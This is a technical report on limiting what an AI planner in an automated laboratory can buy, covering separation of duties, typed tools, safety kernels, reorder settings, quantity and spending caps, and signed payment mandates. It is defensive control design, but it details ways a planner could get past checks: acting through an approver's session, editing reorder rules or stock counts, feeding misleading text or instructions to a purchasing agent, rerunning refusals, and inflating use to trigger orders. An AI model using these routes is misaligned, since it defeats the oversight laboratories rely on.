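#### Where a planner's credentials could reach

Laboratory programs often log in to each other through service accounts, which belong to software, not a person. A planner may need one to read the inventory, and the account's permissions can be broader than intended. Thermo Fisher's inventory software, for example, can send replenishment requests to its purchasing system. A planner that can edit inventory records in a similar system may be able to change which product the software reorders.

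A planner that works through a person's logged-in browser is a bigger problem because it has all of that person's powers. If the person is an approver, the planner may be able to approve its own requests. Giving the planner its own account prevents this and makes its actions identifiable in the records. Bai and colleagues took a similar approach to instruments, giving each one a read-only address for checking its status, while a central service checked the agent's authorisation and recorded each claim on a device. A planner could likewise have read-only access to the inventory and a separate, narrower channel for requests.

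These restrictions are needed even if the planner's prompt tells it not to buy anything. That instruction may make unwanted orders less common, but the separation has to hold when the planner ignores it. Bai and colleagues warn against relying on a model to refuse unsafe instructions, citing tests on real robots in which GPT-6 Astra and other models followed such instructions.

### Purchasing agents

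Companies have also begun to offer AI agents for purchasing. On 23 June 2026, Labviva (2026), which sells procurement software to life-science companies, announced "The Agentic Crew". The company says a large language model coordinates specialised agents that run on smaller models. A purchasing agent looks for the best way to buy a product, a sourcing agent searches for suppliers, and a compliance agent checks every transaction against internal, regional and safety requirements before it goes ahead. Other agents answer questions about fields such as chemistry and genomics. An inventory agent would monitor stock and trigger replenishment, but a footnote lists it and an analytics agent as in development and not for sale.

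Labviva promises a log of every action and says the system fits into customers' existing access controls. The announcement includes no test results and does not mention a person approving orders, although a customer's purchasing system may still require this. The coordinating model can connect to electronic notebooks and laboratory databases as well as purchasing tools, which is convenient for a scientist who wants to order from a notebook. If an AI planner took the scientist's place, the laboratory would need to ensure that access to the notebook did not also give the planner access to purchasing.

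#### Whether a second agent counts as separation

A laboratory can assign planning to one agent and purchasing to another, so that two programs take part in each order. Separation of duties still depends on whether the purchasing agent would stop a request that the planning agent should not have made.

Agents that run on the same model may miss the same problems. Suppose the planner fails to notice that a material would greatly enlarge the reachable set in one case in ten, and the purchasing agent has the same failure rate. If their failures are independent, both miss the problem in one case in a hundred. If they run on the same model and read the same description, they will tend to miss the same cases, and the combined rate could stay close to one in ten. Labviva's specialised models might make different mistakes from a general-purpose planner, but nobody should assume their failures are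 independent without testing them together.

The planner can also influence the purchasing agent through the text it sends. If the purchasing agent reads that potassium permanganate is "for cleaning glassware", it has the same misleading information as the busy human approver in the earlier example. The text could also contain instructions that the purchasing agent mistakes for its own. A safer design sends the purchasing agent only a product number and a quantity, and the agent looks up the product in an independent source.

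Repeated attempts weaken the check further. Labviva says its system flags a suspect result from one agent and runs that agent again. Rerunning an agent makes sense for correcting errors, but a refusal should not be treated as an error. If a compliance agent wrongly accepts an unsuitable order 5% of the time, ten independent attempts give a 40% chance that it accepts the order at least once. A refusal should therefore stand until a person reviews it. A person may be needed anyway when agents disagree, since Bai and colleagues found that disagreements between their agents led to repeated exchanges that people had to resolve.

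A purchasing agent can do useful work without deciding what the laboratory may hold. The one in *Flowr* compares suppliers' prices, quality and reliability, which used to take a lot of staff time. But even a choice between suppliers can affect the bound. If a laboratory lists pure ethanol and the agent buys a cheaper grade made undrinkable with methanol, the laboratory acquires another alcohol. In the earlier example with ten acids, it could then make up to ten more esters. The agent should therefore choose only among product numbers that people have approved.

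A purchasing agent can be a worthwhile extra check if it has its own credentials, a different model and independent information, but it should not make the final decision on new materials. For listed materials, a short program that compares product numbers is a better control, because the planner's explanations cannot change its result.

### Designing checks that a planner cannot talk its way past

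*It's not the Language Model, it's the Tool* (2026) uses the term "typed tool" for a function that strictly specifies the inputs it accepts. Before anything runs, the software rejects any request that breaks the specification. A valid request triggers the same procedure whichever model sent it.

A typed tool for reordering could accept only an entry from the stock list and a quantity up to the permitted maximum. With no field for a product name, supplier or web address, the planner could order a listed material such as acetonitrile but could not request an unlisted one. The tool would have to read the permitted entries from a stock list that the planner cannot edit.

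New materials need a separate form because they are not on the list. Strickland and colleagues point out that structured requests make approval simpler, because a person can inspect exactly what will run. For a purchase, the approver would sign off on one product number and quantity, and the purchasing system would block any order that differed.

Strickland and colleagues also propose checking a whole sequence of actions together, including how the steps depend on each other. Checking one order at a time would miss combinations of materials such as the alcohol and the oxidant in the ester example. Software can check whether a request is complete and consistent, but it cannot determine whether the stated purpose is true. Their design is a proposal, and they describe testing it as the most pressing next step.

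#### A separate program that authorises actions

*Safe-SDL* (2026), a safety framework for self-driving laboratories, gives the final decision to a separate program called a safety kernel. AI models propose plans, the kernel authorises or refuses them, and a third layer controls the equipment. Each action follows a fixed sequence. The planner submits a request, the system locks the resources involved and simulates the action, and the kernel tests the result against the laboratory's limits. The equipment acts only after the kernel authorises the action, and the system then confirms that the outcome matches the plan.

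The framework expresses each limit as a condition of the form cᵢ(x) ≤ 0, where x describes the state of the laboratory, including its inventory. A stock list fits this form. Let qᵢ be the amount of material *i* that the laboratory has bought and still holds or has on order, and let Qᵢ be the maximum on the stock list, with Qᵢ = 0 for unlisted materials. The kernel would then authorise an order only if, afterwards,

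qᵢ − Qᵢ ≤ 0 for every material *i*.

The calculation has to count only what the laboratory bought. If it also counted what the laboratory made, the planner could never make a compound that was not already on the list. (Materials that come in by other routes, such as loans, would need to count as purchases.)

Locking also helps with orders. Suppose the list allows ten litres of acetonitrile, the laboratory has six, and two agents each request four at the same moment. Each request is acceptable by itself, but together they would bring the total to 14 litres. With a lock, the system counts the first order before checking the second, and refuses the second.

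*Safe-SDL* also proposes giving a system more independence as it builds up a record without incidents, typically over hundreds of successful operations. This could be a reasonable way to decide when to let software reorder solvents without supervision, but it would be a poor way to decide when to let a planner choose new materials, because hundreds of correct acetonitrile orders are very little evidence about whether the laboratory should hold a new oxidant.

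### An agent with limits in Toronto

Liu and colleagues tested a design of this kind on a working instrument. Their agent could choose which wells of the oxidant plate to measure but could not control the machine directly. The agent drafted the campaign limits, and the software displayed them on a card with buttons to approve or deny them. After approving the limits, the researcher used a separate switch to allow the agent to act.

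Every request then had to pass several software checks. The agent's own server checked that the request was within the approved limits and that the sample existed. A program on the instrument's computer checked that the method was on an approved list, that the queue had space and that no one else was using the instrument. The agent could not approve a campaign, exceed the limit on injections (each of which measures one sample) or alter the record of its own actions.

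During the campaign, the agent made 465 tool calls, and the checks refused or deferred 12 of them (about 2.6%). Three repeated an earlier request, three were for a well already in the queue, two were attempts to start a campaign that already existed, two conflicted with another session on the instrument, one was made when the queue was full, and one was made before the researcher had enabled the agent's permission to act. No unapproved method ran. Each refusal included an explanation, and the agent adapted. For example, when it did not yet have permission to act, it posted its request in the shared project room for the researcher to review.

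The results are encouraging for everyday use, since the agent could work within the limits without getting stuck, but they are weaker evidence about security. None of the 12 refusals involved an unapproved method, a forbidden well or an attempt to exceed the injection limit, so the checks that most resemble a stock list never had to stop the agent. The campaign also did not test the emergency stop.

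#### How the limit changed

The weakest point was the increase in the injection limit from 20 to 30, which bypassed the approval step because the interface had no way to amend an approved campaign. The campaign used 20 injections, so the original limit would have been enough.

The limit also did not count 12 injections that took place outside the campaign, 11 of them before its approval. This was not improper, but it brought the instrument's total to 32 injections, above a limit that was first 20 and then 30. A quantity limit on a stock list would have the same gap if it counted only orders placed through one channel.

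A laboratory should provide a quick, approved way to amend the stock list before anyone needs it, because people with a good reason and no proper route tend to edit the record directly. It should also prevent everyday accounts from editing that record, including the accounts of people who supervise the planner.

#### What carries over to purchasing

The Toronto study limited measurements, not purchases. An injection of a fraction of a microlitre did not change the range of things the laboratory could make, but a new reagent can expand that range for as long as it stays in stock.

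The same division of labour applies well to purchasing. A planner can propose an order while a separate service holds the list, the credentials and the power to refuse. That service should run in the purchasing system rather than alongside the planner. In Toronto, software on the agent's own server stopped nine of the 12 requests, but the instrument's computer had its own list of approved methods, which gave some protection if those checks failed.

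One-time approval carries over only in part. A person can reasonably approve up to ten litres of acetonitrile in advance, because the order cannot introduce anything new. Approving "up to ten new reagents" would let the planner choose which ones.

Limits on materials may also affect a search differently from limits on measurements. Liu and colleagues replayed their stored measurements in 23 simulated campaigns with limits of one to 28 injections. Every campaign with at least eight injections found the best of the 28 wells. The agent typically reached it at about the seventh injection, versus an average of 14.5 in random order. In the one campaign with 28 injections, the agent worked through the plate in order and did not reach the best well until the 21st. A fairly tight limit therefore did little harm on this plate, and may even have made the agent search more efficiently. But a limit on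 materials can keep the best condition off the plate, so that no choice of measurements can find it.

### Who should be able to do what

The table divides the work among four roles. It assumes that the laboratory allows the planner to request listed materials and suggest new ones.

| Action | Planner | Purchaser | Approver | Receiver |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Read the stock list and inventory | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
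| Record how much an experiment used | Yes | No | No | No |
| Request a listed material | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Suggest a new material | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Add a material to the stock list | No | No | Yes | No |
| Send a purchase order | No | Listed materials only | No | No |
| Record a delivery | No | No | No | Yes |
| Change these permissions | No | No | No | No |

The purchaser can be a person or software, and for listed materials a simple program is enough. The approver should be a person who understands the chemistry or biochemistry, which a budget-holder may not. The receiver checks what arrived and creates the inventory record. The planner cannot be the receiver, because a false record could make an unlisted material look like a listed one.

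Only an administrator outside the four roles in the table, such as someone in the institution's IT department, can change the permissions. The planner must not have access to the administrator's account.

A small laboratory may not have enough people to fill every role separately. If the same person approves, orders and receives materials, the laboratory loses some protection against fraud and honest mistakes. The planner still cannot add to its own stock, because the inventory bound depends only on the division between the planner and everyone else.

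Before relying on the arrangement, the laboratory should test it with the planner's actual credentials. A staff member can log in as the planner and try to order something harmless that isn't on the list, such as a bottle of vanillin, through each connected system. They can also try to add it to the stock list, change the product on an existing reorder and mark a delivery as received. Every attempt should fail and leave a record that someone will read.

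## Reordering listed materials automatically

If the planner cannot change the stock list, software can reorder the materials on it without a person checking every bottle. In *Automating care by self-maintainability for full laboratory automation*, Ochiai, Tahara-Arai and colleagues (2025) count restocking among the chores that people still do in automated laboratories, and they want the laboratory to take over all of them. Reordering listed materials is a good place to start because it brings no new materials into the laboratory. The software still has to order the same material each time, and early enough to keep experiments running.

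### The reorder point

Suppose a laboratory uses an average of 40 mL of acetonitrile a day and a new bottle takes four days to arrive. If it orders when 160 mL is left, it will run out before the delivery about half the time, because it will use more than the average about half the time. It therefore needs some extra, the safety stock. The usual formula for the reorder point, the stock level that triggers an order, is

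reorder point = μL + zσ√L

Here μ is the mean daily use, σ is the standard deviation of daily use, and L is the lead time in days, from the decision to order until the material is ready for use. The laboratory chooses z according to how much risk of running out it will accept.

The first term, μL, is the expected use during the lead time, and the second is the safety stock. If use on one day does not depend on use on another, busy and quiet days partly cancel out. The variance (the square of the standard deviation) over L days is then Lσ², so the standard deviation is σ√L. If total use also follows a normal distribution, z = 1.645 gives a 95% chance that the stock lasts until the delivery. With σ = 10 mL, the reorder point is

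40 × 4 + 1.645 × 10 × √4 ≈ 193 mL.

The remaining 5% risk applies to each order. With one-litre bottles the laboratory orders about 15 times a year, so it should expect a shortage roughly once every 16 months.

Now suppose a person has to sign off each order, which takes two days. The lead time rises to six days and the reorder point to

40 × 6 + 1.645 × 10 × √6 ≈ 280 mL.

The laboratory has to reorder with 87 mL more in stock. It will use about 80 mL of that during the two additional days, and the other 7 mL adds to the safety stock. The sign-off doesn't cause more lost experiments, because the risk of running out before a delivery is still 5%.

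This works only if the laboratory can hold enough stock. If it places one order at a time, it needs 280 mL, or seven days' supply, on hand when it orders. A solution that keeps for only five days would spoil before it was used up, although the laboratory could just about manage with the original 193 mL. A full solvent cabinet or a very expensive enzyme can also prevent it from holding enough.

#### When the assumptions fail

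The formula assumes that average daily use is steady, that each day's use is independent of the others, and that the lead time is fixed. Suppliers don't promise a fixed lead time. Sigma-Aldrich's *General Terms & Conditions of Sale* (2025), which cover sales by its French company, make delivery dates non-binding and allow partial shipments. If the lead time has a standard deviation of s days, the safety stock becomes z√(Lσ² + μ²s²).

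The independence of daily demand is also doubtful when a planner runs the experiments, because it may spend one week on a campaign that needs a lot of acetonitrile and the next on one that needs none. In the extreme case, where demand on every day of the lead time differs from the average by the same amount in the same direction, high days don't offset low ones and the safety stock is zσL.

| Assumption | Four-day lead time | Six-day lead time |
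|---|---|---|
| Independent days, fixed lead time | 193 mL | 280 mL |
| Independent days, lead time varies (s = 1 day) | 234 mL | 317 mL |
| Use rises and falls together, fixed lead time | 226 mL | 339 mL |

Variation in lead time can come from the approver as well as the supplier. A lab needs less stock if its approver always takes two days than if the approver takes two days on average but sometimes replies at once and sometimes goes on holiday.

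### How software triggers an order

Quartzy's *Enable automatic requests for low-stock inventory items* describes a simple version. A user sets a minimum stock level and, optionally, a maximum. When stock falls to the minimum, the software requests enough to reach the maximum, or one unit if there is no maximum. A person then approves and orders it as usual. To avoid duplicates, the software does not create another request while the first is new or pending. The minimum defaults to zero, so a laboratory that never set one would reorder only after running out and would have none of the material until the delivery arrived.

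The records in Emerald Cloud Lab's *Object[Inventory]* can trigger orders automatically. The software adds the current stock to the amount on order, and places a new order if the total is below a threshold. It can also restock solutions that the laboratory mixes itself, by generating a protocol to make more. That protocol uses up ingredients, which may trigger more orders. This preserves the inventory bound if the ingredients are listed, but heavy use of one buffer can cause several purchases.

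Some suppliers run the whole reordering process. Thermo Fisher stocks "supply centers" at its customers' sites, and its *SCMS admin reference guide* (2023) says that these replenish automatically by default.

#### Settings to keep away from the planner

As with standing orders, the most important setting is the product that a reorder rule is linked to. Quartzy takes the product from the inventory item's details, so the planner must not be able to edit those. eLabInventory's *Link Samples to Product Catalog* describes how a user can replace the linked catalogue item with another. The new item must already be in the catalogue, but this helps only if the catalogue contains only listed materials and the planner cannot add to it.

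Emerald Cloud Lab's *UploadInventory* describes a function that creates and edits reorder rules. The function rejects discontinued products and checks that the product contains the material the rule is meant to keep in stock. These checks catch mistakes in the record, but the documentation describes no check that compares the product with a customer's stock list. New rules are active by default.

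The threshold and order size affect only quantities, but the planner should not control them either. It could trigger an order without using anything by raising a threshold above the current stock. The planner might get this control as part of a broader permission. In the retail software described in Lightspeed's *2026-04 Reorder Points Support* (2026), a program with general permission to write inventory data can change up to 1,000 reorder points in one request. If a laboratory's software worked the same way, a planner allowed to record how much solvent it had used could also change the reorder points. Ideagen's chemical-inventory software avoids this by requiring a separate "Edit Limit" permission to set a low-stock level.

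Understating the stock count can trigger an order, just as raising the threshold can. Thermo Fisher's editing form shows the amount in stock beside the minimum and maximum, with plus and minus buttons for all three. A planner with access to the form could lower the count from five bottles to zero, and the software would treat the difference as use. The planner should therefore report use through a channel that accepts only an experiment and an amount, and the software should compare the planner's reports with the volumes the robots dispensed.

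Expiry dates need similar protection, because marking good stock as expired allows more to be ordered. Forecasts also need protection. The planner chooses the experiments, so its forecast may well be more accurate than an average of past use. But if software calculates the reorder point from that forecast, the planner can control the reorder point, so a person should at least set a maximum.

### Making sure the replacement is the same material

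Restocking preserves the inventory bound only if the delivery contains nothing outside S₀ ∪ A, the starting stock plus the approved additions. This applies to everything in the container, including stabilisers and other additives. As a basic test for every replacement, a laboratory can therefore check that each component the supplier declares already belongs to S₀ ∪ A.

The test cannot cover every trace impurity. A litre of solvent that is 99% pure can contain 10 mL of something else, and the supplier may not identify it. The laboratory has to choose a level below which it ignores impurities, and the bound holds only for impurities above that level.

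#### Supplier substitutions

When a product is out of stock, the supplier may offer another. *Purchase Order Acknowledgment with Minor Changes*, an example from X12, a standards body for electronic business messages, describes an aircraft parts supplier that replies to an order with several changes, including a different part number marked with a code for substitution. The supplier then holds the order until the buyer accepts the changes or cancels.

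A laboratory's software could use that pause to compare the substitute's product number with the numbers people have approved for the same entry on the stock list. If it finds a match, it can accept the substitute. Otherwise it should cancel the order or send the substitute to a person as a new material. To avoid delays, the laboratory can approve equivalent products from two or three suppliers in advance. The message can also change the quantity, and the software needs to check any increase against the maximum on the stock list.

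The software should read every order confirmation, even when the supplier does not ask for a reply. Under Sigma-Aldrich's French terms, a delivery is "nonconforming" only if it differs from the supplier's order confirmation. If a laboratory orders butan-1-ol and the confirmation lists pentan-1-ol, the supplier has agreed to send pentan-1-ol, and the laboratory may have no right to reject it.

A discontinued product can lead to the same problem before anyone places an order. Avantor's page for the discontinued *Flow Cell Priming Kit* recommends a similar kit but warns that its manufacturer and specifications may vary. A person might reasonably order the alternative, but reordering software should stop and ask a person first.

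#### Changes in grade or concentration

Two grades of a solvent can share a name and a chemical registry number but contain different additives. Manufacturers often stabilise chloroform with up to about 1% ethanol, while other grades contain a hydrocarbon instead. A litre of the ethanol-stabilised grade can bring 10 mL of ethanol into a laboratory whose materials list does not include it. A replacement grade may leave out components of the listed product but must not add any. A purer grade is therefore allowed, although it may cost more.

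Switching to a stronger solution of a listed substance can let an order exceed the intended quantity limit. One litre of pure acetic acid contains about 17 times as much acid as one litre of a 1-molar solution, so a limit counted in litres would allow about 17 times as much acid after the switch. The software should therefore count grams or moles of each substance. It should also send any increase in concentration to a person, who can consider whether the stronger solution is more dangerous to handle.

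#### Kits

A kit can pass a check on its product number while one of its components exceeds its own limit. Sigma-Aldrich's kit for embedding bone samples, for instance, contains a resin and a catalyst with separate product numbers. If a user of Emerald's software does not choose which component of a kit to track, the reorder rule tracks the first. If a planner then uses up the first component of a two-part kit ten times and never uses the second, the laboratory will buy ten more kits and have ten unwanted portions of the second component.

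The software should check every component of a kit against the stock list before each order and refuse the order if any component would exceed its maximum. Emerald Cloud Lab already has the necessary data, since its *Object[Product]* records include the identity and amount of each component. The same check would catch a supplier adding or replacing a component.

#### Catalogue entries whose contents change

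The contents of a product can change while its product number stays the same, and the buyer may not find out. Under its *Change Notification Program*, Sigma-Aldrich tells customers about changes only to products they have signed up for. It doesn't offer this service for products it distributes for other companies or for its lowest quality segment, MQ100, which it intends for laboratory work outside regulated industries. Many research laboratories buy products of this kind.

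Customers who do sign up will still not be notified of every change. Merck Millipore's guide to these notices, *M-Clarity Program*, covers changes of supplier and substantially different manufacturing routes, but not changes that follow a revised official standard. MilliporeSigma, the group's North American business, sets no fixed period between a notice and the change. Smaller suppliers may promise less. Lab Alley's *Terms and Conditions*, for example, allow it to change specifications without notice.

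A matching barcode does not guarantee that the formulation is unchanged either. *Declared net content*, a rule from GS1, the organisation that manages the product numbers behind barcodes, requires a new number for any change in the declared amount. GS1's *Declared formulation or functionality* requires one for a new formulation only if the change both affects legally required information on the package and is one the brand owner expects buyers to notice when telling the two versions apart.

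The laboratory should therefore approve a product number together with a dated copy of the specification. Before each order, the software can compare the current specification with that copy and send any difference in composition to a person. This will miss changes that the supplier does not publish, which is one reason to inspect deliveries as well. Some products are unsuitable for automatic reordering, and a person should review each order for them. For example, Promega's *Early Access, Catalog and Catalog (FT) Products* describes materials still in development, which the company may change without notice and sells without a certificate of analysis (a record of test results for the batch).

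### Indirect purchasing

A planner that cannot change any setting can still make the laboratory buy more of a listed material by using more of it. Each extra litre of acetonitrile it uses leads to an order for another litre. This can happen without the planner intending it, for example if it repeats every measurement five times or rinses the equipment more often than necessary because nothing in its instructions discourages waste.

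At Emerald, the planner might be able to trigger an order without using any of the material. The software's figure for current stock excludes anything requested for a confirmed experiment. If a planner confirmed ten experiments that needed 50 mL of solvent each, the figure would fall by 500 mL before any of them ran, and the software might place an order. If the planner then cancelled the experiments, the laboratory would have both the original solvent and the new bottle.

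*Agentic AI Framework for Smart Inventory Replenishment* (2025) describes supply-chain systems that adjust reorder levels in real time. This is more of a concern in a self-driving laboratory, where the planner determines demand, than in retail, where customers do. If the planner doubled its use of acetonitrile to 80 mL a day, an adaptive system would order twice as often and raise the reorder point from 193 mL to about 353 mL. A laboratory should keep the reorder point fixed until a person has looked into the increase.

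Requiring sign-off for each order is not enough, because the approver sees the same request for one litre of acetonitrile whether the planner uses 40 mL a day or 80 mL. The higher rate only shortens the time between orders from 25 days to 12 or 13, which an approver who handles hundreds of requests could easily miss. Each request should show recent use, the usual rate and the experiments that used the material.

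Indirect purchasing leaves the inventory bound in place, but it lets the planner effectively control the total quantity. A laboratory that cares about quantity has to limit it separately.

### Caps on quantity

A laboratory can limit the size of each order, the amount it holds, or the amount it uses over a period. The table compares these three limits for the acetonitrile example, in which normal use is 14.6 litres a year and the lead time is four days.

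| Cap | Example | Most the laboratory could use in a year | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Order size | 500 mL per order | No limit | More orders to process |
| Quantity held or on order | 1 litre | About 91 litres | Shortages if the cap is too low |
| Use per period | 1.3 litres in any 30 days | About 17 litres | Delays in busy periods |

A cap on order size mainly protects against mistakes, such as a request for 100 bottles instead of one. It has little effect on the total purchased, because the software can place another order whenever it needs to. Reducing the order size from one litre to 500 mL would raise the number of orders at normal use from about 15 to 29 a year, but it would not stop any experiments.

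A cap on the quantity held at one time is useful for fire safety as well, but it limits the yearly total only loosely. Orders take four days to arrive and count towards the cap in the meantime, so the laboratory can order at most one litre every four days. That comes to about 91 litres a year, more than six times normal use. The cap also doesn't limit how much the laboratory accumulates of products made from the material. If a planner turns ethanol into ethyl acetate and stores the ethyl acetate, the laboratory holds less ethanol and can buy more.

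To avoid shortages, this cap has to be at least the reorder point plus the size of one order. With a six-day lead time and 500 mL bottles, that is 280 + 500 = 780 mL, so a one-litre cap is enough. With one-litre bottles, the same cap would prevent the laboratory from ordering until it had run out. It would then go without acetonitrile for six days in every 31, or about 19% of the time, compared with four days in every 29, or about 14%, with the original four-day lead time. In this case, the two-day sign-off does reduce the number of experiments, but buying smaller bottles would prevent the shortages.

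Only a cap on use directly limits what the planner can consume. The reorder formula can be used to set the cap, with a 30-day period in place of the lead time. Normal use plus a margin is 40 × 30 + 1.645 × 10 × √30 ≈ 1,290 mL, or about 1.3 litres. The cap should apply to any 30 consecutive days, because one that resets each calendar month would let the planner use 1.3 litres on 31 January and another 1.3 litres the next day.

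This cap can delay experiments even when there is plenty on the shelf. A legitimate campaign that used 80 mL a day would reach the cap on the 17th day and then have to wait about two weeks, unless a person raised the cap. The cap has to be enforced by the software that authorises experiments or the software that controls the robots, because the purchasing system does not track what happens to a bottle after delivery. If neither keeps reliable records of use, a cap on purchases per period is the nearest substitute, although the planner could still use up the existing stock in a day.

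In the Toronto simulations, a tight limit made the agent less likely to find the best well. Liu and colleagues report that it never found the well with one or two injections, found it in two of three campaigns with four, and always found it with eight. With 12 or more, it also ranked all six oxidant systems correctly every time. Liu and colleagues recommend that a human expert set the limit deliberately and specify whether the agent should find the best condition quickly or study the whole plate. Their results come from one plate and at most three campaigns at each limit, so a laboratory cannot use them to decide how much acetonitrile to allow.

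For most solvents, caps on order size and on the quantity held, plus an alert when use rises, are probably enough. A cap on use is worth the delays when the total amount of a product matters. That cap should cover every listed material that can supply the same ingredient. For example, if a laboratory stocks both acetic acid and ethyl acetate, capping only the acid would not limit the total supply, because ethyl acetate can also be a source of acetic acid.

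## Setting spending limits for an AI planner

A spending limit takes less work to set than quantity caps, which a laboratory has to set for each material. A single limit covers everything a planner buys, and most purchasing systems can already enforce one. It protects the laboratory's money well but does little to preserve the inventory bound, because a material's price is a poor guide to what the laboratory can make with it.

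### What $5,000 can buy

Suppose a planner may spend $5,000 a month on any materials it chooses. It could buy ten new materials at $500 each, or a hundred at $50. With a closed stock list, which nobody can add to, it could buy no new materials, whatever its budget.

The laboratory in the ester example starts with ten acids and ten alcohols, which give 100 esters. If the planner buys *k* new materials, half of them acids and half alcohols, the number of esters rises to (10 + *k*/2)². The table compares four ways to spend the same $5,000.

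| Purchases | New materials | Esters the laboratory can make |
|---|---|---|
| Acetonitrile, already on the list | 0 | 100 |
| A $50 oxidant, and acetonitrile with the rest | 1 | 200 |
| Five acids and five alcohols at $500 each | 10 | 225 |
| Fifty acids and fifty alcohols at $50 each | 100 | 3,600 |

A smaller budget is only a partial safeguard. With $500 a month, the planner could still buy the oxidant, or ten new materials at $50 each. The budget also renews every month, and earlier purchases stay on the shelf. If the planner spent the full $5,000 on $50 materials every month for a year, the laboratory would have 1,200 new materials and could make 372,100 esters, provided suppliers sell that many different acids and alcohols at that price. Free samples would not count towards the budget.

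A limit low enough to keep out cheap new materials would also block routine orders. Something similar happened in US federal laboratories in 2025. An executive order of 26 February froze spending on government cards for 30 days, with some exceptions (Sabin Center for Climate Change Law, *Trump Administration Freezes Spending on Government-Issued Credit Cards*). The Department of Government Efficiency also limited card use to one dollar, and researchers struggled to get reimbursed for routine expenses such as laboratory mice (Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, 2025). Staff at one pest-identification laboratory had stockpiled reagents before the limits took effect (Undark, *Federal Science Hamstrung by DOGE's Credit Card Spending Limit*, 2025), so a very tight limit can increase the stock a laboratory holds, at least for a while.

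### What money limits do well

Money limits are good at containing runaway orders. Suppose a fault makes the reordering software buy a $200 bottle of enzyme every minute. A monthly budget of $5,000 would stop it after 25 bottles. Without a limit, the laboratory would order 1,440 bottles in a day, costing $288,000. Quantity caps might miss the problem if the fault is in the stock count, but the finance system tracks spending separately.

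Spending limits also cap losses from fraud and overcharging. A stock list alone permits acetonitrile at any price, so a dishonest supplier could charge ten times the usual amount for it.

Limits can also save time, because a laboratory can let small orders through without a separate review. The US government introduced purchase cards in the 1980s for this reason. Until then, staff needed a procurement officer even for small purchases, which was slow and kept offices from meeting immediate needs, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Misuse of Government Purchase Cards*. *Governmentwide Purchase Cards* (2008), by the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal spending for Congress, cites an estimate from the agency that runs the card programme that the cards saved about $1.8 billion a year compared with paper-based purchasing. An AI-run laboratory can save in the same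 way on listed materials without affecting the bound.

### Kinds of limit

| Limit | Example | What it contains | What it still allows |
|---|---|---|---|
| Per order | $500 | One expensive mistake | The same purchase split into two orders |
| Per period | $5,000 in any 30 days | The total loss | Many cheap new materials |
| Per supplier | $2,000 a month | Overcharging by one company | New materials from that supplier, or from others |
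| Per product category | Laboratory chemicals only | Purchases unrelated to research | Any new chemical |

The usual way to enforce a per-order limit is an approval threshold. The purchasing system sends any order whose total is above the threshold to a person for approval. It can also add up orders by month or by supplier. These checks cover only orders placed through the system, so a planner with a card number could bypass them by buying elsewhere.

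With a restricted card, the bank checks whether each purchase is allowed. At the US National Archives, most cards had a limit of $3,500 per purchase in the 2024 financial year. Each card also worked only with certain types of business, which the bank identified by a merchant category code. To buy from another type of business, staff had to ask the finance office to add its code, or the bank would reject the purchase.

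The category code describes the seller, so it is an even cruder control on materials than the product categories in purchasing systems. Exceptions also tend to accumulate. NARA OIG's *Audit of NARA's Purchase Card Program* (2025) examined 24 purchases from non-standard categories and found that in 19 cases the finance office had not obtained enough information to justify adding the code. Cardholders could keep using an added code until someone removed it, and the agency had no process for removing codes.

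### Signed mandates for AI agents

An ordinary card payment does not show whether a person wanted the purchase or an AI agent made it by mistake. Google announced the Agent Payments Protocol (AP2) in September 2025 to address this. Version 0.2 followed in April 2026, according to Eco, and its development is moving to the FIDO Alliance, an industry group that sets standards for secure logins.

The scheme uses mandates, digitally signed statements of what an agent may do. A checkout mandate covers the goods and goes to the seller. A payment mandate covers the money and goes to the companies that handle the payment. Either can be "closed", covering one specific purchase, or "open", setting conditions for a purchase the agent will choose later.

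If the person is present at the end, they see the finished cart and sign two closed mandates. If they want the agent to buy something in their absence, the process has more steps. AP2's *Agent Payments Protocol Documentation* uses shoes as an example, but the steps would be the same for a bottle of acetonitrile:

1. The agent drafts two open mandates. They might allow one bottle, with either of two product numbers, from a named supplier, for at most $200.
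2. A "trusted surface" displays the draft to the person. This is a screen that runs on ordinary code, with no language model involved.
3. The person confirms their identity, for example with a fingerprint, and approves. The trusted surface signs both mandates with the person's key. The mandates include the agent's own public key, so no other agent can use them.
4. The person leaves. The agent fills a cart, and the supplier returns a signed record of its contents.
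5. The agent signs two closed mandates for that cart with its own key.
6. The company that holds the card details checks the payment against the conditions on money and issues a one-off payment token.
7. The supplier checks the cart against the conditions on goods and takes the payment. The agent receives signed receipts.

The conditions in the open mandates determine how much freedom the agent has. They can limit the size of each payment, the total across repeated payments, how often the agent may pay, and whom it may pay. A mandate with only these conditions would let the agent choose which products to buy.

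A further condition, on "line items", specifies the acceptable product numbers and the quantity of each item, and the cart has to match exactly. If the person approved one bottle of acetonitrile and the agent added a bottle of vanillin, the supplier's software should refuse the whole cart. Several product numbers can satisfy the same item, which would suit a laboratory that has approved equivalent products in advance.

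#### What a laboratory would need to add

The AI planner drafts the mandate, so the person who signs it could be relying on the planner's description of the purchase. The documentation describes each item by a number and a title. The laboratory's own software should check the number against the stock list before the person sees the request, so that nobody approves an unlisted product because its title is familiar.

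The supplier is responsible for checking that the agent is allowed to buy the goods. The company that releases the payment receives the amount, the supplier's name and a digital fingerprint of the cart, but not its contents. This protects the buyer's privacy, but it leaves the supplier, which profits from the sale, as the only outside party able to enforce limits on what the agent buys. The laboratory should therefore run the same check itself before it lets the agent submit the order.

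AP2's *Agentic Payment Protocol (v0.2)* also forbids an agent to use another open mandate until it receives a rejection for the previous one, so that it cannot buy twice on one approval. A laboratory shouldn't rely on the planner to follow this rule, and should have the service that holds its payment details reject a second use. Mandates should also expire quickly. The specification recommends the shortest period that lets the agent finish its task, and the documentation's example mandate expires after an hour.

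The line-items condition is less suitable for standing orders, because one mandate cannot yet cover a list of goods across several purchases. A person who approved ten bottles of acetonitrile could not let the agent buy them one at a time. For now, a laboratory that usually buys with purchase orders would probably do better to copy the design within its purchasing system. A person would sign the list, and a separate program would check each order against it.

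### What audits of purchase cards found

People have used purchase cards with spending limits for decades, and audits of these cards give some idea of how well such limits work in practice. For its 2008 report, GAO tested two random samples of 96 transactions each from the year ending June 2006. One sample covered purchases over $50, and the other covered purchases over $2,500, which were subject to extra rules.

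| Evidence missing | Purchases over $50 | Purchases over $2,500 |
|---|---|---|
| Proper authorisation | 15% | 35% |
| Receipt by someone other than the buyer | 34% | 30% |
| One or both | 41% | 48% |

The figures have a margin of error of about ten percentage points. Larger purchases more often lacked authorisation, but the auditors tested them more strictly by also checking for competing quotes. Ten of the 34 failures lacked these quotes, and without those ten the rate would have been about 25%.

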